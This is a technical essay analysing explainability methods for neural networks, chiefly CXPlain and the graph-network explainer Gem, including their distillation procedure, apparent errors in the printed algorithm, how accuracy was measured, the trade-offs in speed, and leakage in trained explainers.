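CXPlain's lead is less convincing for two reasons. One of the NeurIPS reviewers noted that the test may be closer to CXPlain's training objective than to those of its competitors. CXPlain learns which blocks increase the loss when masked, and the test masks blocks and measures a similar quantity. Schwab and Karlen also took the absolute values of every method's scores to put them on a common scale. LIME and SHAP, a general-purpose estimator of Shapley values, can give a pixel a negative score because it counts against the class. Once its score is made positive, such a pixel can rank among the most important,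 and masking it would then raise the log odds and make the method look worse. CXPlain's scores are always positive, so taking absolute values doesn't change them.

Once trained, CXPlain was also much faster than LIME and SHAP, and about as fast as gradient-based methods. Training took between five and nine minutes, plus the time to calculate the scores. The comparison with LIME and SHAP favors CXPlain, because each of them used 10,000 altered copies of every image. Calculating the increases in loss directly, without a trained explainer, would have taken about 2% as many evaluations as either method.

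In a smaller demonstration, CXPlain explained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that classified Twitter messages as positive or negative with 76.32% accuracy. A random forest has no gradients, so fitting a mask by gradient descent wouldn't work. Schwab and Karlen judged the highlighted words by eye, so the demonstration shows only that the method runs on such a model.

### How certain the predicted scores are

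A trained explainer can predict scores incorrectly, and Schwab and Karlen propose a way to estimate by how much. They train an ensemble of $M$ explainers, each on a new training set of the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement. The median of the explainers' outputs is the feature's score, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles is a 90% interval. A wide interval means the score may be unreliable.

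A test of the intervals on MNIST compared each block's predicted rank with its rank by the actual change in log odds. Among the blocks with the largest actual changes, those with wider intervals tended to have larger errors in predicted rank. This correlation was already significant with five explainers and was stronger with 100.

However, the intervals cover only one source of error. Every explainer in the ensemble learns from loss increases calculated the same way, so if masking distorts those increases, all the explainers learn the same distortion and the interval can still be narrow.

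### Negative scores break the shares

Schwab and Karlen describe the shares $\omega_i$ as numbers between 0 and 1, which is true only if no loss increase is negative. In the example above, the three scores add up to 0.374. Dividing each score by this sum gives shares of 1.08 for edge a, 0.06 for edge b and −0.14 for edge c. The shares still add up to one, but they are not probabilities, and computing the KL divergence requires the logarithm of a negative number for edge c.

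Dividing by the sum of the scores can also cause problems. If the molecule had only edges b and c, the sum would be −0.032, and dividing by it would reverse the signs, giving the helpful edge b a share of −0.71 and the harmful edge c a share of 1.71. The shares are undefined if the sum is zero, which happens when the positive and negative scores cancel exactly or when no single removal changes the loss.

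Something therefore has to be done to the negative scores before training on a KL divergence. Schwab and Karlen don't explain how they handle them. The two obvious repairs give different answers:

| Edge | Loss increase | Share, unrepaired | Share, negatives set to zero | Share, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.405 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| b | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| c | −0.054 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.11 |

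Clipping negative scores to zero makes a harmful edge look the same as an irrelevant one. With absolute values, edge c outranks edge b, so the ranking shows how strongly each edge affects the loss but not the direction. Clipping is better for finding the edges that support the correct class, while absolute values are better for finding every edge the network responds to, as long as the reader doesn't mistake a high score for support.

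A loss that accepts negative targets avoids the problem. Gem trains with root mean square error, which accepts a target of −0.054. An explainer whose last layer produces only positive outputs still could not match that target.

Shares also discard the overall size of the effect. Loss increases of 0.0009 and 0.0001 give shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and so do loss increases of 0.9 and 0.1, although in the first case neither edge made any practical difference. The word "share" can also mislead, because edges can duplicate or depend on one another, so their individual loss increases generally do not add up to the increase from removing them all together.

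### The true label or the predicted one

CXPlain and Gem both calculate the loss against the true label. Using the predicted label instead would make no difference when the target network's prediction is correct, but it can reverse the sign of a score when the prediction is wrong.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.2, and deleting an edge raises it to 0.5. The score against the true label is $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$, so the edge harmed the network's accuracy. The deletion also lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.8 to 0.5, so the score against the predicted label is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470$, and the edge supported the prediction. The scores have opposite signs because the first measures the edge's effect on the network's accuracy and the second measures its effect on the prediction.

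Explaining a network's mistake requires finding the edges that supported the wrong prediction. Sorting by the true-label score puts these edges at the bottom of the list and the edges that favoured the true label at the top. With Gem's target networks, this problem affects about 3% of the examples in Tree-Cycles and 21% of those in NCI1.

In the Gem paper, Lin and colleagues calculate the scores from the true label, but their main test counts how often the target network keeps its prediction when it receives only the explanation. When the network misclassifies a graph, the highest-scoring edges favour the true class. A subgraph of those edges may well correct the mistake, which the test would count as a failure.

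With more than two classes, the true-label score can miss an effect. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that CXPlain gives no importance to pixels that change the prediction from one wrong class to another. For example, a network might give the true class a probability of 0.1 and two wrong classes 0.7 and 0.2, and deleting an edge might swap the two wrong classes' probabilities. The loss against the true label would not change, but the loss against the originally predicted label would rise by 1.25. This can't happen in Mutagenicity or NCI1, which have two classes, but it can in BA-Shapes, which has four.

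Comparing all the probabilities, as PGExplainer's loss does, also avoids having to choose a label. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs is the average of the loss increases for all the classes, weighted by their original probabilities. In the three-class example it is 0.63. But it is never negative, so it can't show whether an edge supported or opposed the prediction.

The software library PyTorch Geometric leaves the choice to the user. Its tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* distinguishes "model" explanations, which concern the network's prediction, from "phenomenon" explanations, which concern the pattern in the data. According to the library's reference pages, an explainer calculates its loss against the model's output in the first case and against the target label in the second. The term "phenomenon" overstates what scores like Gem's measure, because they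 still come from the network's output. If the network ignores the chemical group that makes a molecule mutagenic, the bonds in that group will have loss increases near zero.

True labels also have the practical drawback that new graphs usually lack them. This is a large part of the case for training an explainer. Another reviewer asked what CXPlain gains by learning to predict the shares when one could calculate and report them. In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Schwab and Karlen agreed that calculating the shares directly is preferable if labels are available, for instance when debugging a model during development. Lin and colleagues say much the same about Gem. But the target network always supplies a predicted label, so a user who wants the prediction explained can calculate the scores for any graph. The remaining reason to train an explainer is then speed.

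A trained explainer is also least dependable when the target network is wrong. CXPlain's explainer is given neither the true label nor the prediction, so it would have to recognise the target network's mistakes from the input alone. If the target network is right on 97% of the training examples, the explainer learns almost entirely from correct predictions. The reviewer who raised the point about wrong classes similarly argued that people mostly want explanations for failures, where it is hard to guarantee that the explainer will match the target model.

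### Loss, probability and log odds

The rise in loss is one of several possible measures of a removal's effect. The simplest alternative is the fall in the probability of the class. Another is the fall in its log odds, which for two classes is the change in the gap between the network's two raw scores, or logits. A single logit is less suitable because it can change a lot without affecting the prediction. If a removal raises both logits by 3, for example, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before.

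For one graph and one class, the loss, the probability and the log odds all rank the edges in the same order, because each depends only on the probability that remains after an edge is removed. All three therefore give the same explanation when it keeps the $K$ highest-scoring edges. The choice of measure does affect the sizes of the scores, comparisons between graphs and the training of an explainer to predict the scores.

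| Change in the probability of the class | Fall in probability | Loss increase | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.60 (edge a) | 0.30 | 0.405 | 1.792 |
| 0.90 to 0.88 (edge b) | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.205 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 (edge c) | −0.05 | −0.054 | −0.747 |
| 0.9999 to 0.9990 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 2.303 |
| 0.5000 to 0.0909 | 0.41 | 1.705 | 2.303 |
| 0.010 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.303 | 2.312 |

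The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of saturation. In both, the removal lowers the class's logit by 2.303 relative to the other class's. The loss rises by 1.705 when the class's probability starts at 0.5, but by only 0.0009 when it starts close to 1. Near a probability of 1, the loss increase is almost equal to the fall in probability. Near zero, it is close to the fall in log odds, as the last row shows. Removals that leave the prediction confidently wrong therefore get large scores, while those that make a very confident prediction slightly less confident get small ones.

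Whether saturation is a fault depends on what the scores are for. If removing any single edge leaves the predicted probability almost unchanged, a small loss increase is a correct sign that no single edge was critical. But a small score doesn't mean that the network made little use of the edge, because the logits may have changed a lot. The log odds show this change, but they also treat a fall from 0.9999 to 0.9990 as more important than one from 0.90 to 0.60, which few users would accept if they care about the decision itself.

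Saturation can also skew an explainer's training if the targets are raw loss increases, because the graphs on which the network is unsure or wrong have the largest values and can dominate. CXPlain prevents this by using shares that add up to the same total for every example. But this also scales up the tiny differences in saturated examples to match the rest, and much of the training may then go toward fitting differences too small to matter.

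## How Gem trains a network to predict edge contributions

To train Gem, Lin and colleagues first use the loss increases to reduce each training graph to a small subgraph, a procedure they call distillation. They then train a second graph network, the explainer, to predict the edge weights of these subgraphs from the original graphs. Only the first stage uses the target network, to compute the losses.

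To illustrate both stages, suppose a target network with three GCN layers predicts whether a node belongs to a triangle. Node A belongs to one, and the network assigns this a probability of 0.90. A's computation graph has six nodes and six edges. A, B and C form the triangle, D is connected to A, E is connected to C, and F is connected to E. The nodes have no features.

### Distillation

The procedure in the appendix of the Gem paper comes to four steps.

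1. Calculate the loss increase of every edge on the intact graph, and sort the edges from lowest to highest.
2. Make a copy of the graph and try to delete the edges from it in that order. If the explanation has to be connected, keep only the largest connected piece after each deletion.
3. If a deletion raises the loss, undo it and record the rise as the edge's weight. Otherwise let it stand, so that the next edge faces a smaller graph.
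4. Delete the edges with the lowest weights until $K$ remain, again keeping only the largest piece where the explanation has to be connected.

In the example, with the connectivity rule on, the steps give these results:

| Edge | Probability with only this edge removed | Loss increase | Outcome of steps 2 and 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C–E | 0.93 | −0.033 | deleted | none |
| E–F | 0.90 | 0.000 | deleted along with C–E | none |
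| A–D | 0.86 | 0.045 | kept | 0.044 |
| B–C | 0.40 | 0.811 | kept | 0.795 |
| A–C | 0.33 | 1.003 | kept | 1.131 |
| A–B | 0.30 | 1.099 | kept | 1.131 |

Deleting C–E cuts off the tail and raises the probability to 0.93, so Gem keeps the deletion and removes E–F too. Deleting any of the other four edges from the smaller graph lowers the probability to 0.89 for A–D, 0.42 for B–C, and 0.30 for A–B or A–C. A–B and A–C have the same weight because B and C are in symmetric positions once the tail is gone. If $K$ is 3, step 4 deletes A–D and leaves the triangle.

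The second round of deletions detects some effects that the loss increases miss. In the earlier example of a toxic molecule with two interchangeable bonds, each bond has a loss increase of zero. Distillation deletes whichever bond comes first in the order. Deleting the other would then lower the probability from 95% to 5% and raise the loss by 2.94, so distillation keeps that bond.

*OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) presents a later explainer from largely the same group and criticizes Gem's distillation for treating edges as independent of one another. This is true of the initial ranking but only partly true of the whole procedure, because each trial deletion takes account of the earlier ones. However, the procedure accounts for this dependence in only one order of deletion, and ties in that order are broken arbitrarily.

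Under the connectivity rule, deleting an edge that is the only link to part of the graph also removes everything on the smaller side, so the edge's weight includes the contribution of that whole branch. In node classification, the largest piece, which is kept, might not contain the node whose label needs explaining. The printed procedure doesn't cover this case.

For a molecule with 30 bonds, distillation runs the target network up to 61 times: once on the intact graph, 30 times for the loss increases and up to 30 times for the trial deletions. Before the sorting, the printed algorithm also has an extra step that removes the edges with the lowest scores and recalculates the scores of the rest, but it doesn't specify how many edges to remove. The trial deletions then start from the full graph again, so it is unclear whether the removed edges come back.

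### Two errors in the printed algorithm

As printed, the algorithm sets the weight of a kept edge to the loss before the deletion minus the loss after it. Only edges whose deletion raises the loss get a weight, so every weight is negative, and the most important edges have the lowest weights. The last step sorts the weights in ascending order and deletes edges from the front of the list, so it would delete the most important edges first.

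A smaller error is that the last step keeps deleting edges while the graph has $K$ or more, so it stops at $K-1$.

With $K = 3$, the sign and count errors together make the printed algorithm delete A–B and A–C, which leaves A–D and B–C. These two edges don't touch, so the connectivity rule discards one of them and the explanation is a single edge. If only the sign is corrected, the algorithm deletes A–D and then B–C, which breaks the triangle.

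The sign is probably a misprint rather than a fault in the experiments. The explainer's scores all lie between 0 and 1, so if the important edges had negative targets and the others had targets of zero, it would do best by scoring every edge close to zero and could not learn to tell them apart. Anyone reimplementing Gem should reverse the subtraction, delete only while more than $K$ edges remain, and compare the result with the official code. Ecosyste.ms' *ICML2021-Gem* (2021), a software index entry, lists that code as last updated in April 2022.

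### The explainer network

The explainer is a graph autoencoder, a design that Kipf and Welling introduced for predicting missing links. An encoder turns each node into a vector, and a decoder uses the vectors to score pairs of nodes. Gem trains the autoencoder to reproduce the weights from distillation instead of the graph's own edges, which are the usual target.

For node classification, the explainer's input has to indicate which node to explain. Lin and colleagues label each node with its distance from this target node, so A gets 0; B, C and D get 1; E gets 2; and F gets 3. Each label becomes a vector with a single 1 in the matching position. For link prediction, they suggest labelling each node with two distances, one to each end of the link.

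Whole graphs have no such central node, so Gem labels their nodes with the Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm, which repeatedly replaces each node's label with a code for its current label and those of its neighbours. After a few rounds, nodes with different surroundings usually have different labels.

Gem describes these labels as the node's feature vector. The Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm can start from atom types or from identical labels, and Lin and colleagues don't specify which they used for molecules. With identical starting labels, the explainer would receive only how the atoms are connected and would have to recognise a nitro group without information about which atom is nitrogen.

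The encoder has three GCN layers, which output 32, 32 and 16 numbers per node. With four distance labels, it has $4 \times 32 + 32 \times 32 + 32 \times 16 = 1{,}664$ weights, not counting any constant terms. In the example, B and D start with the same label, but the first layer gives them different vectors. Before the layer multiplies by its weights, B's vector has 0.29 in the position for label 0 and 0.62 in the position for label 1, while D's has 0.35 and 0.50 because D has fewer neighbours.

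The decoder multiplies the final vectors of two nodes entry by entry, adds up the products and applies the sigmoid function. If $Z$ is the matrix with one row for each node, the scores are

$$\hat{A} = \sigma(ZZ^T)$$

An edge scores close to 1 if the vectors at its ends are long and point in similar directions, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and close to 0 if they are long and point in opposite directions. The matrix also includes scores for pairs such as B and D that have no edge between them, but Gem leaves these out of the explanation.

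Suppose the trained explainer scores A–B at 0.88, A–C at 0.86, B–C at 0.73, A–D at 0.18, C–E at 0.08 and E–F at 0.05. Keeping the three highest-scoring edges gives the triangle A–B–C without running the target network again. Gem applies the connectivity rule during distillation, so the trained explainer follows it only to the extent that it has learned to.

### Training

Gem trains the explainer on the same graphs as the target network, such as 3,468 molecules from Mutagenicity and 300 nodes of BA-Shapes, in batches of 32 for 100 epochs. These graphs are convenient because their labels are available, but a target network is often more confident on graphs it was trained on, so the loss increases may be smaller than on new graphs.

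Training minimises the squared difference between the explainer's scores and the distilled weights. The main text of the Gem paper gives the loss as the root mean squared error, and the appendix gives it as the mean squared error. For a single batch, the same scores minimise both. A theoretical part of the appendix instead treats $Z$ as random and has the explainer minimise an entropy like GNNExplainer's, which doesn't match the training procedure in the rest of the paper.

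The targets and the outputs also have different scales. A sigmoid's output stays below 1, so it can't reach the weight of 1.131 for A–B or the 2.94 of the toxic molecule. Dividing by the largest weight in the graph would turn the triangle's weights into 1, 1 and 0.70, but the paper doesn't mention rescaling. Without rescaling, training would push the scores of all edges with weights above 1 towards 1, and the differences between them would be lost.

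It is also unclear whether the error covers the whole matrix or only the existing edges. A molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has 435 pairs of atoms, 404 of them without a bond. If all pairs count equally, much of the training goes into giving low scores to unbonded pairs.

### Edges with a direction

The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so an edge from $i$ to $j$ always gets the same score as an edge from $j$ to $i$. In *Gravity-Inspired Graph Autoencoders for Directed Link Prediction*, Salha, Limnios and colleagues (2019) made this point about graph autoencoders in general and showed that standard ones predict directed links poorly.

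Distillation can assign different values to the two directions of an edge. If a target network takes direction into account, deleting the edge from $i$ to $j$ might raise the loss by 0.8, while deleting the reverse edge might have no effect. The explainer must give both edges the same score, and the score that minimizes squared error is 0.4. PGExplainer doesn't have this restriction, because its network receives the two vectors concatenated and can respond differently if they swap places.

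The restriction has no effect on Gem's four datasets, where edges have no direction. It matters more for payments, where a fraud investigator would want to know who paid whom. *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025), for instance, uses a Granger-causal explainer to find the edges behind a fraud classification.

Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured how discarding edge direction affects GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They built a dataset called DiLink by joining two graphs with one-way or two-way edges. They then compared the usual practice of making every edge two-way with preprocessing that preserves direction, using AUC to score agreement with the known correct edges.

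| Dataset | GNNExplainer, direction discarded | GNNExplainer, direction kept | PGExplainer, direction discarded | PGExplainer, direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLink-Motif | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| BA-Shapes (undirected) | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |

Keeping the direction raised the AUC by about 0.13 where direction mattered and made almost no difference on BA-Shapes. However, the preprocessing also changed the graphs used to train the target networks, so some of the gain may come from a target network that learned the right pattern rather than from a better explanation of the same network. The experiment measures the effect of ignoring direction in both the target network and the explainer. Gem has a different problem, because its explainer is symmetric but the network it explains may well use direction.

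Sun and colleagues' results on real data are harder to use. On the Cora citation network, their "Fid+" score for PGExplainer rose from 0.291 to 0.914 when they kept the direction. They define this score as the network's confidence on the explanation minus its confidence on the full graph. A score of 0.914 would mean that the network's confidence on the full graph was below 0.09, so they probably didn't use the definition they printed.

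Several decoders would remove the restriction. Salha and colleagues describe a simple one that splits each node's vector into a half for outgoing edges and a half for incoming ones, then scores an edge from the source's outgoing half and the target's incoming half. In Gem, each half would have 8 numbers, and the encoder would need no extra weights. *Directed Graph Auto-Encoders* (2022) also computes separate source and target vectors in the encoder. *SynCircuit* (2025), which generates circuit designs, adds a learned vector to the source node's vector before multiplying it with the target's. These designs predict or generate edges, so their results don't show how well they would work in an explainer.

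### Nodes with the same position

Two nodes are structurally equivalent if swapping them, along with other nodes where necessary, leaves the graph unchanged. A GCN gives such nodes the same vector if their starting labels match. *Labeling Trick* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is a problem for scoring pairs of nodes. In its example, nodes 2 and 3 are equivalent, but node 1 shares a neighbour with node 2 and not with node 3. A graph autoencoder still gives the pairs 1–2 and 1–3 the same score, because it computes each node's vector without considering the other node in the pair.

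The same thing can happen with existing edges. Prismane is a molecule whose six carbon atoms sit at the corners of a triangular prism. All six are equivalent, so Gem's explainer has to give the nine bonds between them the same score. But deleting a bond that forms the side of a triangle leaves its two ends with a common neighbour, which isn't true of a bond that joins the two triangles. A target network can respond differently to the two deletions, and the explainer can't reproduce the difference.

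The inner product also prevents the decoder from scoring an edge between two equivalent nodes below 0.5, even if the target network ignores that edge. The two nodes have identical vectors, and the inner product of a vector with itself can't be negative. The edge therefore always ranks above any edge with a negative inner product. The two-layer perceptron that *OrphicX* puts before its decoder doesn't help, because it maps identical vectors to identical vectors.

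Equal scores are often correct. If a symmetry of the graph maps one edge onto another and leaves the explained node in place, removing either edge must increase the target network's loss by the same amount. Distillation can still give them different weights. If the two interchangeable bonds in the toxic molecule are mirror images, one gets a weight of 2.94 and the other gets none, depending only on which came first. The explainer can't learn this arbitrary choice and has to give both bonds the same score, which is arguably a better explanation than the target it was trained on.

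Distance labels remove only some of these ties, because they do not distinguish equivalent nodes at the same distance from the explained node. Zhang and colleagues prove that marking both nodes of a pair before running a sufficiently expressive network solves the problem. Gem would then need a separate run for every edge, which is 31 runs for a molecule with 31 bonds. Calculating the loss increases directly takes 32 runs of the target network, so a trained explainer would lose most of its computational advantage.

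### Explaining without the target network

Once trained, the explainer receives only the graph, not the target network's prediction, so its scores describe the network as it was during distillation. If the owner retrains the target network, Gem must recompute the loss increases, distill new subgraphs and train a new explainer. This is modest work for molecules, since distilling 1,000 from Mutagenicity took 90 seconds. A more serious risk is that a company might update a model behind an online interface without telling its users. The old explainer would still produce plausible scores, which would not reveal the change. An easy safeguard would be to occasionally delete a few high-scoring edges and check the loss.

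The explainer also uses less of the graph than the target network does. In graph classification, the target pools information from all the nodes, while the explainer scores an edge from the surroundings of its two ends. With three layers, these surroundings extend about three bonds from each end, plus whatever the Weisfeiler–Lehman labels add. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group. Deleting the bond that attaches a nitro group matters a great deal if that group is the only one, but hardly at all if there is another at the far end of the molecule. The explainer gives the bond nearly the same score in both cases because it has no information about the distant group.

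Explainers that work on one example at a time avoid both problems but are much slower. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports that, for a network that detects unusual links, a trained explainer took 0.66 milliseconds per edge, while a separate optimisation for each edge took 178 milliseconds. The separate optimisation had higher fidelity.

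### The cost of one explanation

Lin and colleagues give the time to explain a new graph as $O(|E|)$, meaning it grows linearly with the number of edges. This is correct for the encoder, since a GCN layer sends one message along each edge in each direction. Calculating the distance labels and selecting the $K$ highest scores also take linear time.

The decoder is the exception if a program computes its formula as written. The product $ZZ^T$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, and *FastGAE* (2020) gives the time to compute it as $O(dn^2)$ for $n$ nodes with vectors of length $d$. Gem's claim does hold if the program multiplies only the vectors at the ends of existing edges, which takes $O(d|E|)$ time.

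The difference is trivial for molecules, since the full matrix for 30 atoms has only 900 entries. But a popular account in a social network can easily have 10,000 people within three hops. If its computation graph has 10,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, the full matrix has 100 million entries, 2,000 times the number of edges to score.

### What the user has to know

The abstract of the Gem paper claims that the method requires no "prior knowledge on the graph learning tasks", but the main text says that choosing the graph rules requires understanding the principle of the learning task, and that the characteristics of the data are the most crucial factor. For example, a user needs this knowledge to decide whether an explanation must be connected, as it must be for functional groups but need not be for tissue samples.

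If a molecule is toxic because of two separate groups, the connectivity rule may force distillation to discard the smaller one, and the explainer will learn to do the same. Turning the rule off can leave disconnected bonds that chemists could not interpret.

The user also has to choose $K$. On the artificial datasets, Lin and colleagues based it on the size of the planted motif, which is useful information about the correct explanation. On the molecules, they used the distribution of graph sizes. Distillation also needs labelled examples. For node classification, it also needs the number of layers in the target network, or an upper limit, to determine how far the computation graph extends.

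These requirements are still easier to meet than needing a list of known motifs or access to embeddings and gradients. The number of layers is often public, and the user only has to choose whether to apply the connectivity rule for each task. But a user who knows nothing about the task has no principled way to make that choice, and the target network's losses can't be used to make it, because the rule exists to make explanations readable to people.

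## Learned explainers compared with removing the edges directly

Lin and colleagues tested Gem against GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, Mutagenicity and NCI1. For each test node or molecule, every method picked its $K$ highest-ranked edges, and the target network classified the subgraph that those edges formed. The explanation accuracy is the percentage of these subgraphs that passed. Some of the results are:

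| Dataset | Edges kept ($K$) | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| BA-Shapes | 9 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| Tree-Cycles | 8 | 92.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 15 | 66.3 | 67.1 | – |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 83.4 | 80.9 | – |
| NCI1 | 15 | 56.9 | 59.3 | – |
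| NCI1 | 30 | 72.8 | 72.0 | – |

Gem scored highest in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and $K$ in the full results. On BA-Shapes with five edges, it scored 93.4, which is 30% higher than PGExplainer's 71.9 and 13% higher than GNNExplainer's 82.4. The paper's abstract reports a relative gain of up to 30%, which the main text mistakenly describes as the gain over GNNExplainer on this dataset. Gem had a larger gain on Tree-Cycles with six edges, where it scored six times as high as GNNExplainer.

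The BA-Shapes test set is also small. The paper lists 50 test nodes, but GNNExplainer's scores on it are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the comparison used 34. If so, each node accounts for 2.9 percentage points, and Gem's lead over GNNExplainer for five-edge explanations is about four nodes.

Gem's clearest loss is to PGExplainer on Tree-Cycles with six edges ($K = 6$). This is a severe test because the planted cycle also has six edges, so one wrong choice leaves a path instead of a cycle. PGExplainer scored highest here, but its score fell to 77.0% with eight edges, presumably because the two extra edges changed the target network's prediction even though the cycle was still there.

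At $K = 15$, Gem trailed GNNExplainer by about four of 434 test molecules on Mutagenicity and ten of 410 on NCI1. These differences are small enough to be chance, but $K = 15$ is the hardest setting, since it keeps only about half of the average molecule's roughly 30 bonds. At $K = 30$, the explanation of any molecule with 30 bonds or fewer is the entire molecule, so every explainer gets the same result on it.

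Lin and colleagues followed PGExplainer's original set-up and ran it only on mutagenic molecules. With 15 edges, PGExplainer scored 22.5%, against 64.0% for Gem and 60.0% for GNNExplainer. With 30 edges, PGExplainer scored 72.3%, Gem 85.0% and GNNExplainer 75.8%. They also compared the log odds on the whole molecule with the log odds on the 15-edge explanation. Gem's differences clustered more closely around zero than the other two methods', so its subgraphs came closer to preserving the network's confidence.

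### What explanation accuracy counts

The Gem paper describes a good explanation as one that leads to the same prediction as the whole graph, but it gives no formula for explanation accuracy. In *ACGAN-GNNExplainer*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reran Gem's official code as a baseline for their own explainer and gave a formula for explanation accuracy, the share of test cases in which the target network assigns the same class to the explanation and the whole graph.

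Their numbers fit a different definition, in which explanation accuracy is the share of explanations that the network assigns to the *true* class. If the sufficiency gap, which they also report, is the network's accuracy on whole graphs minus that share, the two measures should add up to the accuracy on whole graphs. On each dataset, their sum is almost exactly the same for every explainer and explanation size. It is 94.1% on BA-Shapes, 97.1% on Tree-Cycles and 87.1% on both molecular datasets, and the first two totals equal the accuracies of Gem's target networks on whole graphs. If explanation accuracy counted unchanged predictions, the total would vary.

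Gem's original scores probably count the true class as well, because some of GNNExplainer's scores on BA-Shapes are identical in the two papers, for example 88.2% with six edges and 91.2% with seven.

The difference matters when the target network is wrong. An explanation that faithfully reproduces the mistake then counts as a failure, while one that leads the network to the correct answer counts as a success. This favours Gem, whose training uses true labels, over GNNExplainer, which normally explains the predicted class. At $K = 15$, Gem's 56.9% and GNNExplainer's 59.3% are also not much better than guessing, which would match the true class about half the time because NCI1's two classes are roughly equal in size.

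### The accuracy lost by predicting

Gem's explainer learns to imitate distilled subgraphs, so its results depend on how good those subgraphs are and how well it predicts them. Lin and colleagues report the accuracy of the distilled subgraphs separately, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in the prediction step.

| Edges kept | Mutagenicity, distilled | Mutagenicity, predicted | NCI1, distilled | NCI1, predicted |
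|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90.7 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 56.9 |
| 20 | 94.2 | 78.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| 25 | 95.2 | 82.1 | 96.8 | 68.9 |
| 30 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 97.1 | 72.8 |

With 15 edges, the predicted explanations score about 25 points lower on both datasets. On Mutagenicity the gap shrinks to 12 points at $K = 30$, where many explanations contain the entire molecule, but on NCI1 it stays between 24 and 28 points. Gem and GNNExplainer never differ by more than seven points on these datasets. The choice between removing edges directly and predicting the result therefore seems to matter much more than the choice between the two explainers.

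However, the gap overstates how much prediction itself worsens the results, for two reasons. The molecules may differ, because distillation runs on training molecules while the explainer's scores come from test molecules, on which the target network is probably less accurate. Distillation also uses the true labels, which the trained explainer doesn't receive. On NCI1, the target network classifies 78.6% of whole molecules correctly but 97.1% of distilled subgraphs with 30 edges. Removing edges can't give the network new chemical information, so much of this improvement probably comes from using the true labels to choose the edges.

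A fairer comparison would distil the test molecules using the target network's predicted class, then run the trained explainer on the same molecules. The Gem paper doesn't include this experiment, so how much of the 25 points comes from poor prediction is unknown.

### When training pays for itself

Lin and colleagues report the average time to explain one instance after training. The distillation times in the table below come from the paper's appendix and are averages over 1,000 Mutagenicity molecules and 3,000 NCI1 molecules.

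| Milliseconds per instance | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 265.2 | 204.5 | 257.6 | 259.8 |
| Direct removal (distillation) | – | – | 90 | 62 |
| PGExplainer | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | – |
| Gem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Gem's advertised speed-up of up to 110 times comes from comparing it with PGExplainer on Mutagenicity (5.5 divided by 0.05). Gem's time is given to only one significant digit, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 100 to 120. On the artificial datasets, Gem is about 13 times as fast as PGExplainer. It is about 5,000 times as fast as GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity.

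Direct removal is roughly three times as fast as GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity and four times as fast on NCI1. Running all the single-edge deletions through the target network in one batch could make it faster. Only the trial deletions have to run one after another.

A learned explainer saves time overall only if it explains enough new molecules to make up for the time spent preparing it. In the Gem paper, training the explainer on 1,015 Mutagenicity molecules took 5.67 seconds. Distilling that many molecules takes about 91 seconds, so the total is 97 seconds. Gem then saves about 90 milliseconds per new molecule compared with direct removal, so it takes less total time after roughly 1,080 new molecules. Compared with GNNExplainer, it takes less total time after about 380.

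The learned explainer saves time overall after far fewer new molecules if the training molecules needed explanations anyway. Distillation has already explained those molecules, so the explainer only has to make up for the 5.67 seconds of training, which takes 63 new molecules.

More training data raises the break-even point. Distilling all 3,468 training molecules would take 312 seconds, and training the explainer would add about 19 seconds if training time grows in proportion to the number of molecules. Gem would then have to explain about 3,700 new molecules before its total time matched that of direct removal, but the dataset has only 869 others, which direct removal could explain in 78 seconds. For a study of Mutagenicity itself, training on the full set therefore takes more time than it saves. It makes sense when a service explains a steady stream of new graphs, when computation graphs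 are very large, or when a user needs an answer within a millisecond.

Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, reach a similar conclusion about speed for a class of methods in which they include Gem. In their experiments, explainers that learn from an entire dataset were faster on new graphs than those that fit each explanation separately, and generalised better to unseen graphs.

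### Hiding the answer in the mask

A trained explainer can appear accurate by predicting the class and encoding that prediction in its choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this problem, often called leakage, in methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. Both are trained to improve the predictor's accuracy.

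One such method, L2X, learned to classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to do this. The selector had learned to classify the whole image and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it picked. For example, a pixel near the top left might mean "3" and one near the centre "7". The predictor had learned this code, so the pixel's colour hardly mattered.

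Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each extra feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

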